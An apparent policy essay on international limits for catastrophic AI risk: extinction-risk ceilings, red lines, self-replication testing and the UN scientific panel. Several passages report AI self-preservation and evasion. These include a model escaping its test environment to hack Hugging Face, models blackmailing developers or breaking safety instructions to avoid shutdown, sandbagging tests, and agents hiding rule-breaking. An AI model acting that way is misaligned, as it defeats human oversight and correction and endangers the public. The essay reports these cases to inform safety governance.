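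In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) cite the Compton story, which they call apocryphal, and name the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". Max Tegmark, one of the researchers, wants companies to calculate it before they build such systems and estimates it at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hopes a shared estimate from several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules.

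Estimating the Compton constant wouldn't determine how much risk is tolerable, so the constant could complement Russell's ceiling but not replace it. Engels and colleagues tried to take a first step toward estimating it by having weaker models supervise stronger ones in games. At one fixed gap in ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. The researchers acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight. Losing control also wouldn't necessarily cause extinction, so states would need a second estimate of how often it would.

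Their formula for repeated risks applies to a ceiling. If developers take a gamble every τ years and each gamble has a probability p of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after t years is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With one gamble a year, that chance falls to half after about 69 years if p is 1%, and after about 69 million years if p is 1 in 100 million. If developers took ten gambles a year, each could carry only a tenth of the risk to keep within the same yearly limit.

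*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a much looser limit by counting the benefits of AI. In its welfare model, transformative AI is worth having only if the chance of immediate, one-off extinction is below 0.28%. That is 280,000 times Russell's looser annual allowance, and equals about 22 million expected deaths. The leaders' estimates would exceed even this limit if they referred to extinction. If AI instead brought a continuous risk of extinction that grew with people's consumption, then under the model it would not be worth having at any level of risk.

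### Whether states may accept any risk of extinction

Some people would object to Russell's ceiling however low it was, because agreeing on a number means agreeing to some chance of killing everyone. Russell himself raised the problem of consent when he asked, speaking to Whitworth, who gave those who want to build AI as fast as possible the right to make humanity go extinct "without asking us". Governments that agreed on a ceiling would not have everyone's consent either. Many people cannot vote, and children would bear the risk for longest.

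The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes this objection more precise in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that others may override this right only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A farmer who never uses AI and gains little from it could reasonably say that a global ceiling fails this condition. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, also estimated in 1969 that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

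Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war killing everyone and one killing 99% is far greater than the difference between the 99% war and peace. Nick Bostrom (2013) estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. At that figure, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives a year, compared with 80 if only people alive today are counted. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is impatient with debates that count every life until the sun burns out, and thinks more ordinary harms are far likelier. But even if a future life had a thousandth of the weight of a present one, the expected loss would be equivalent to 100,000 present lives a year instead of 80.

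The sociologist Ulrich Beck made a more political objection in *Risk Society* (1986). He argued that whoever sets a legal limit on a pollutant has also agreed to some pollution, and that such limits allow people to be poisoned a little. Similarly, an AI company that estimated its risk at half the permitted level might conclude that it was entitled to double that risk.

The usual reply is that zero risk is impossible, which Hansson accepts in general because a right never to be exposed to risk would rule out driving a car. The reply is less convincing for frontier AI, because states could bring the risk close to zero by banning it. However, a ban would leave some risk from secret projects and would give up any help AI might offer against other dangers. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, or roughly 1 in 3,000 a year. If AI within Russell's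 looser ceiling reduced that risk by 1%, it would prevent over 300 times as much extinction risk as it was allowed to create. But AI might also make engineered pandemics more likely, and this calculation supports only developers who can show that they are under the ceiling.

A better reply is that refusing to name a number leaves a much higher risk in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that no developer it assessed states its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI sets a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage) but no tolerance for losing control. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers have been able to propose their own unverifiable thresholds because society has never decided how much AI risk it accepts. If Hubinger is right, the world is now living with an extinction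 risk of 1% a year or more, and a ceiling of 1 in 100 million would rule out nearly all of that risk. The reply doesn't work against campaigners who want a ban, since they are not proposing to leave the present risk in place.

States could also answer Beck by requiring developers to keep reducing risk even after it falls below the ceiling, as nuclear regulators require of operators. How demanding this would be depends on whose lives states count when they weigh a safeguard's benefit against its cost. Suppose they value a life at $10 million, and a safeguard would halve a risk of 1 in 100 million a year. If they count only people alive today, the safeguard saves 40 expected lives a year and is worth $400 million a year. If they count Bostrom's future generations equally, it saves 50 million expected lives a year and is worth $500 trillion a year, several times the world's yearly output, so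 almost no safeguard would be too expensive.

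## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and categorical limits

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on things that AI systems must never do and that people must never do with them. Stuart Russell, who proposed the ceiling on extinction risk, also signed this call, whose limits involve no probabilities. As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any such list. A red line is easier to state than a risk threshold, and people who disagree about the probabilities can still support it. But enforcing most of the suggested red lines would require a test, and states would be choosing how much risk to tolerate when they set the pass mark.

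### What the campaigners asked for

More than 200 prominent people signed the call at its launch, including 10 Nobel laureates as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, has also signed. The heads of state and ministers on the list are all former ones, so they can lend the campaign authority but cannot commit their countries.

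Some of these people had already drawn up red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Russell, Yao and Yoshua Bengio agreed on five. One ruled out AI that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve this and help with it. The other four covered systems that unduly increase their own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about these dangers. The statement is good evidence that experts from the two leading AI countries can agree on wording. However, they did not have to settle what "unduly" or "substantially" meant, and none of them was negotiating for a government.

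The organisers of the Global Call define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They don't endorse a particular list, because they want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions, but they give ten examples. Six are prohibitions on using AI to:

- make decisions about launching nuclear weapons
- kill people without meaningful human control
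- carry out mass surveillance or social scoring
- deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human
- produce sexual images of children or manipulate minors
- manipulate large populations with superhuman powers of persuasion

The other four concern what the systems themselves can do. Developers could not release AI agents without controls if the agents could disrupt critical infrastructure, or deploy systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. They also could not build systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

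Governments have already accepted some of the proposed red lines in principle. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, which was easy because neither wanted to hand that decision to AI. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is not legally binding, and mass surveillance has continued in some of the countries that adopted it, so a government's support for a red line is weak evidence that it will comply.

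Several of the examples are less categorical than the definition suggests. The persuasion example sets a capability threshold, since it applies only to systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels". So does part of the cyber example, which applies when AI finds and exploits software flaws systematically faster than defenders can fix them. The organisers also cite companies' safety frameworks as red lines already in operation, and quote OpenAI's promise to halt further development of a model with a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could resume development after that, so the promise sets a condition and does not prohibit development "under any circumstances".

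### Progress by the deadline

The organisers hoped states would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and agree on a fuller list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They also hoped that by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start treaty talks. The New Delhi declaration set no thresholds, and in early December there was still no agreement.

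The campaigners got diplomats to discuss red lines. They held six workshops in five countries in six months and had contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The organisers see this as a sign of potential convergence. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already favour them, and all six dangers appear among the campaign's own examples. Agreeing on a list of dangers is also much easier than agreeing on where to draw each line.

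Many more leaders in office took up the broader concern in September 2026. A statement published that month by the President of the Republic of Finland says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China. It does not list prohibited systems. In November the signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). If states agreed on red lines, comparable results would help them check whether a model had crossed one.

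Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His request overlaps with the campaigners' but would give states until late 2027.

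### Türk's call and the statement on self-improvement

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for red lines in his opening statement to the Human Rights Council, *HRC63* (2026). He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to agree on them "at a minimum", with independent verification. The supply chain includes countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make chipmaking machines and memory chips. These countries have few leading AI developers but could put pressure on developers elsewhere.

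Türk said that AI that "escapes its testing environment", or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is too powerful. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both had already happened in some form. In July OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than one laboratory had also seen blackmail in its own evaluations. If escaping from a test had been an agreed red line, no one would have known that a model could cross it until one did. States would also have needed to decide what the developer must do next, since "too powerful" could mean deleting the model, retraining it or building a more secure test environment.

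A week later, Türk wrote in an open letter that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), he also urged the United States and China to align their approaches so that their competition did not encourage a race to the bottom.

On 24 September two groups that manage the Global Call, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, joined AI Safety Connect in a more specific appeal. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The signatories object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent parties can verify. They also want auditors, not companies, to decide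 what to test, and an authority that can require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally.

The Global Call's example covers only self-improvement without human authorisation, so a company could comply by authorising every step, however dangerous the result. The 2026 statement fixes this weakness by covering authorised self-improvement too. But it would allow the practice once it was safe, so governments would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

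They would also have to decide when AI self-improvement has gone too far. In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects self-improvement to come from many compounding improvements in models, tools and the ways AI agents work together. It says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would be easy to state, but that share alone doesn't show whether people are losing control of the work.

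Other campaigners did not want to wait for a common threshold. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) was written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also signed the September statement. An immediate limit would probably have to rely on the companies' own measurements, because nobody has agreed on better ones.

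### A ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban Miotti (2026) proposes in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* is about as strict as a red line can be, since it rules out a whole kind of system regardless of its purpose or its developer's precautions. People could support it whether they put the chance of disaster from superintelligence at 2% or 90%.

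Nobody has a superintelligent system to test. If a developer learned from a test that it had built one, it would already have broken the ban and might not be able to control the system. States would therefore have to stop developers earlier. Suppose forecasters thought the next training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally producing superintelligence. The regulator would have to decide whether to allow the run, and the ban alone would not settle this.

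Some campaigners want a ban that could be lifted. *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), a declaration that the public can sign, would keep superintelligence illegal until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably". Scientists would struggle to reach that consensus without some idea of how small a chance of disaster counts as safe. A ceiling like Russell's might therefore determine when the ban ended. A permanent ban avoids this question, but it would give up any benefits superintelligence could bring, even if people later learned to build it safely.

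### Advantages and gaps of a categorical limit

The main practical advantage of a red line is that states can adopt it without agreeing on a probability. Most people can also understand a rule that AI must not copy itself across the internet, whereas few have a feel for the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100,000.

A simple prohibition also makes a violation more shameful. A developer that estimated its risk at 1 in 8,000, when the limit was 1 in 10,000, could call this a technical disagreement. It would have more trouble defending a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers. Governments accused of using chemical weapons in recent decades have generally denied it rather than tried to justify it. The organisers of the Global Call point out that inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.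 Inspectors could identify and weigh those chemicals, but the abilities of an AI model are harder to identify and measure.

The organisers also cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines as proof that middle powers can create a binding treaty without the largest military powers. This precedent is less encouraging for frontier AI, because a country that bans self-replicating AI is still exposed to systems from countries that have not banned it. Clearing minefields, by contrast, makes a country's own people safer whatever other countries do.

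A red line also does not cover dangers that fall just short of it. A ban on self-replication alone would not have covered the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face, because escaping is not self-replication. If twenty developers each had a model that could almost copy itself, the ban would allow all twenty models, while a cap on total risk would cover them. One small improvement, or a combination of two models with different skills, might then be enough to cross the line.

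### Enforcing a ban on self-replication

States may soon need to enforce a red line on AI self-replication. The organisers of the Global Call cite expert forecasts that AI could be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

Suppose states agree that no AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without human authorisation. If inspectors wait for this to happen, they may be unable to find and shut down all the copies, so they have to test in advance whether a model can do it. For example, they could put the model in a sealed replica of a company's network, tell it to escape, and count how often it gets a copy of itself running on another machine.

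A model that fails in 100 out of 100 attempts might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). So 100 failures would only let inspectors conclude, with about 95% confidence, that the rate was below 3%. They would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 10,000. States have to decide how many attempts are enough.

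The inspectors also need a safety margin. The model might do better in real use than in the test because someone gives it better tools, or because it deliberately underperformed in the test. Suppose the inspectors assume that its real success rate could be ten times higher than the tests indicate. After 30,000 failed attempts, they would assume that at most 1 in 1,000 real attempts would succeed. If the model made 50 real attempts a year, and 1 in 500 successful escapes led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be at most 50 × 1/1,000 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000.

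If states accepted 100 failed attempts instead, the same assumptions would allow a yearly risk of up to about 3%, 300 times as much. The prohibition would have the same wording in both cases, so states that adopted it would have a ceiling on risk whether or not they had discussed one. To meet Russell's looser ceiling by testing alone, inspectors would need about 300 million attempts without a success, so they would also have to rely on other evidence, such as how securely the developer stores the model.

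Nuclear inspectors already use numerical thresholds to check compliance with a categorical limit. Most countries have promised never to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA, which the organisers of the Global Call suggest as a model for an AI inspectorate, checks this partly by looking for missing nuclear material. For plutonium, its inspectors use a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, and they choose how many items to examine based on the probability they want of detecting a loss of that size.

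Defenders of red lines can accept this arithmetic and still deny that states have agreed to any risk. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt lets some murderers go free, but murder remains illegal. Similarly, a model that passed the test and later copied itself would still have crossed the red line. Its developer would be accountable for the breach and could not argue, as it might under a risk ceiling, that the risk was within the permitted limit. Red lines therefore change who is to blame, which partly answers Ulrich Beck's complaint that a legal limit permits some harm. This does less to protect the people exposed, because their chance of dying depends on how strict the test is.

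States could also agree on a test without agreeing on how dangerous an escape would be. The calculation's figure of one in 500 is a guess, and nobody has the data to improve it. One government might think that one in ten escapes would end in catastrophe, and another might think one in 100,000. They would probably disagree about the risk from a given model, but both might accept a requirement of 30,000 failed attempts. The more worried government would probably want a stricter test and the two would have to bargain, but both could check whether a developer had met the agreed requirement. For risks this uncertain, that is a strong argument for writing the limit as a red line with a published test.

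Some red lines need much less testing. A government can build its nuclear command system so that every launch requires a person's approval, though it is unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine the system. *Say No To Reckless AI* similarly rules out systems "designed so that they can self-replicate", and inspectors could check whether a developer had given a model access to its own files. But a capable model might find a way to copy itself that nobody designed, much as OpenAI's model found a way out of its test environment. States would still need to test for this and decide how many failed attempts to replicate were enough for a model to pass.

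## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Governments that disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is could ask scientists from many countries to estimate the risk together, and then negotiate a limit based on the estimate. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting where governments discuss its findings. But the panel has not estimated the probability of a catastrophe, and governments have not given anyone a mandate to negotiate a limit.

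### A proposal for scientists to suggest thresholds

While states were still designing the panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving it a working group on AI capabilities and risks. A key objective could be to produce an agreed definition of risk and "possible thresholds" for evaluating it. The definition would cover malicious use, malfunctions and loss of control, and the group would draw on the work of AI safety institutes and on risk management in other industries.

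Morse and colleagues proposed that independent experts write an annual report and a council of 40 states approve it. The council would aim for consensus, but a two-thirds majority of 27 states could approve the report or change its wording. Any state could add a dissenting footnote. They preferred majority approval to the consensus rule of the UN's climate panel because they wanted a report every year.

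Letting states object in footnotes would be a serious weakness for a risk threshold. For example, 38 states could approve a threshold while the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, each rejected it in a footnote.

### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the panel, included neither the council of states nor a working group on risk. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments.

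The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The first 40 came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. UN staff cannot serve, candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The United States and China have two members each, although their companies develop almost all the leading models. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

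The panel synthesises existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. Under this mandate, it could tell states, for example, that frontier AI carried a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe a year, but not that this risk was too high. It could probably set out several possible risk limits and the likely consequences of each, as long as it didn't recommend one.

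The resolution also restricts the panel to non-military AI. This would leave a large gap in any limit based on the panel's work, because the same model can help companies write software and armies hack computer systems.

Each year the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

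### The preliminary report of July 2026

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

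The panel did not give a probability of catastrophe or propose a threshold. The word "may" is compatible with a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 million. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, which also gives no probability. Engineers cannot guarantee that a nuclear reactor will never melt down, but regulators still license reactors because they can compare an estimate of the risk with a limit.

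The panel was more willing to use uncertain numbers about the economy. It noted that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of about ten, and cited median forecasts from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters. It could have treated catastrophic risk the same way by reporting existing research, such as the 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, along with reasons to distrust the survey. But the panel had first met only four months earlier and needed broad agreement among its members, who would probably have found catastrophic risk harder to agree on than productivity.

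The report does identify some of the missing evidence. AI is progressively reducing the expertise people need to develop biological weapons, but the panel thinks the extent of this risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. Any estimate of the yearly risk of a pandemic would depend on this information.

The panel also observed that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their risk thresholds. The developers set these thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. The panel did not suggest who should set them instead.

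The panel wrote in its report that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this would prohibit any system with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. That would be stricter than any of the proposed numeric limits, including Stuart Russell's ceiling, and hard to reconcile with the panel's non-prescriptive mandate. The panel probably meant a substantial potential, but governments would then have to decide how much is substantial.

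According to the panel, policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because by the time they have the evidence they need to make good decisions, it may be too late to act. This is a good argument for setting a provisional limit and revising it later, as Raman and colleagues recommended. The panel did not draw that conclusion, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who is free to give political advice, came closer when he told governments "do not wait" at the launch (UN News, 2026).

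### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a test. The hack took place between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system, according to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

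States could use this definition in an agreement, but they would have to decide what "reliably" means. Suppose a company's staff can stop a misbehaving agent 999 times out of 1,000. If agents misbehave 10,000 times a year, the staff will fail to stop them about ten times. Most people would tolerate that many failures from agents that book meetings, but not from agents that can switch off a power grid.

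The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. This seems right, since having stopped one incident is weak evidence that people could stop a more capable agent. But governments still have to choose a policy without knowing the probability. They could let developers continue until someone shows that the risk is too high, or make them wait until they can show that it is low enough. The panel's brief undermines one argument for the first policy, that an unproven risk is probably small, but does not recommend either policy.

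Bengio said the incident combined three things that researchers had long considered dangerous together: agents with a goal their developers did not intend, enough ability to pursue it, and an environment that did not stop them. Governments could most easily regulate the environment, because an inspector can check whether a test network is connected to the internet much more easily than a model's goals. Yet the panel is more worried about the goals, because current training methods can give agents aims that nobody chose. Such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done.

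Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model rather than of corporate oversight. They think it neglected corporate liability, a tried and tested remedy. The press release calls overlooked cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", so the disagreement is partly about emphasis, but it still affects what kind of limit would help. Governments could reduce the risk through security rules and lawsuits, without estimating anything about a model's goals, if carelessness was the main cause. But if training was the main cause, a company with excellent security could still lose control of a more capable model.

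Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's opacity. This would be a bigger problem if governments used its findings to decide which models companies may build.

The panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. It also looked at how other high-risk industries manage risk. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu mentions incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but not the numeric risk targets that aviation uses alongside them.

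### What governments said in Geneva and New York

The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), EU representative Roberto Viola said UN members had never before all gathered for a meeting dedicated to AI governance.

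Limits did come up. Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. Panellists wanted human rights principles to become concrete obligations and red lines, according to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade. But the co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines, found "emerging convergence" only on four more general points:

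- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Governments could agree with all of this without accepting any limit on catastrophic risk, and many were more immediately worried about being left behind. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, said developing countries feared they would be unable to catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). A limit on frontier AI would not directly restrict a country without frontier developers, but its government might suspect that the limit would preserve other countries' lead.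 Negotiators could probably win more support by combining a limit with help in getting computing power and skills. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly paired its ban on new nuclear-armed states with access to civilian nuclear technology.

World leaders spoke more urgently at the General Assembly in September. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The next day Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure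 of incidents.

Chinese laboratories had already reached opposite conclusions about whether the same models could copy themselves, so common tests would help states enforce a limit. Pacing would require a way to tell when developers were moving too fast, and a limit on risk could provide one. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to go further and license only systems that companies can guarantee are controllable and safe. If Bengio is right that science cannot currently offer such a guarantee, this rule would stop development of the most capable systems for now.

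No negotiating mandate followed. Guterres had asked states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, but they would have to start any negotiations themselves, and his term ends in December 2026.

### Independence and political legitimacy

In climate policy, scientists estimate the risk and states decide how much of it to tolerate. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated how much more carbon dioxide people could emit from 2020 onwards without warming the planet by more than 1.5°C. It estimated 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below that level and 300 billion for an 83% chance, a difference of about five years of emissions at the current rate. The IPCC did not tell governments which chance to take. Governments had chosen the temperature goals themselves in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

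The AI panel cannot yet offer governments a comparable choice. To do so, it would have to estimate, for example, how the chance of a catastrophe changes with the capability level at which developers must stop.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that a scientific panel needs credibility and political legitimacy. Too much government involvement makes its findings less credible, but complete isolation from governments can make them irrelevant to policy. Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A full cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

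AI changes too quickly for that process. A six-year assessment begun when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would appear in late 2028. The AI panel reports every year and does not need governments' approval. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, governments adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

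Keeping the panel independent of technology companies and the UN's own offices has also proved difficult. Governments widely agreed on protecting it from technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Oweke also reports that states were unwilling to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, yet that office now coordinates the secretariat. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

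A government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily dispute its findings later. Governments do not approve the AI panel's reports, so a government that disliked the panel's estimate could say, when negotiating a risk limit, that it had never accepted the estimate. Governments could reduce this problem by approving only the estimates that a negotiation relied on and leaving the rest of the report to the scientists. This would be faster than the IPCC's procedure, although a state with a lot to lose could still delay approval.

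### A panel without a negotiation to feed

Even an excellent estimate would not become a limit unless states negotiated one. The IPCC's reports inform governments that meet every year under a climate treaty, whereas the AI panel's reports go to a two-day discussion that ends with a summary. Before the Geneva meeting, Ressa asked whether member states would "move".

This objection is correct about the current situation, but the IPCC started in much the same position. When it published its first report in August 1990, there was no climate treaty. The General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments signed a convention in 1992. The parties did not formally adopt a 2°C limit until 2010. A scientific panel can therefore help start a negotiation, but twenty years would be far too long to wait for a limit on frontier AI.

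The resolution on the AI panel does create one opportunity where a government could propose a limit on catastrophic risk. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which could include such a limit. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to create the panel, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. If the other governments agreed to the proposal, they would have a subject for further talks, but still no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

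Governments could also ask the panel for the estimates they would need. In 2015 they asked the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and it reported in 2018. The AI panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. The subjects it has listed for future briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets. Governments could ask it to collect the published estimates for loss-of-control incidents of different severity and judge how much confidence each estimate deserves. They may need to ask soon, because the Assembly can also use the review to decide whether the panel continues.

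## A common method for estimating catastrophe risk across states

A limit on risk means little unless states that examine the same model reach similar estimates. Suppose states agreed that no model may create more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If one government's experts put a model's risk at 1 in 10,000 and another's put it at 1 in 123, the first government would approve the model and the second would call the approval a breach, even if both had worked honestly. A less honest government could pick the method that gave the answer it wanted. States that adopt a limit also need a common method for estimating a model's risk, which they don't have yet.

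### From a scenario to a probability

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has developed one of the most detailed public methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes it in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The method starts with a scenario that specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. In one of the nine scenarios, a moderately resourced gang holds a small company's data to ransom. People who investigate ransomware have some idea of how many gangs there are and how often they succeed, whereas nobody can say how likely "AI-enabled cybercrime" is.

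The next task is to break the scenario into a chain of events. Yearly damage depends on the number of gangs, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the cost when it does. To succeed, a gang must complete several steps, such as getting into the network and spreading to other machines. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the gang has completed the previous one. Without that assumption, the combined estimate can be too low. For example, if half of all gangs are skilled and complete each of two steps 80% of the time, while the rest manage 20%, the average for each step is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true rate for completing both steps is 34%, because most gangs that get past the first step are skilled.

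The researchers first estimate these figures for attacks without AI, using past cases and intelligence on criminals. They then use two sets of hacking tasks to estimate what AI adds. Experts estimate how likely each step would be if the gang had a model that could solve a given task but nothing harder. After they do this for a range of tasks, anyone can use a new model's test results to look up the estimate for that model. The lookup stops working when models can solve every task, because a dangerous model and an even more dangerous one would then get the same results.

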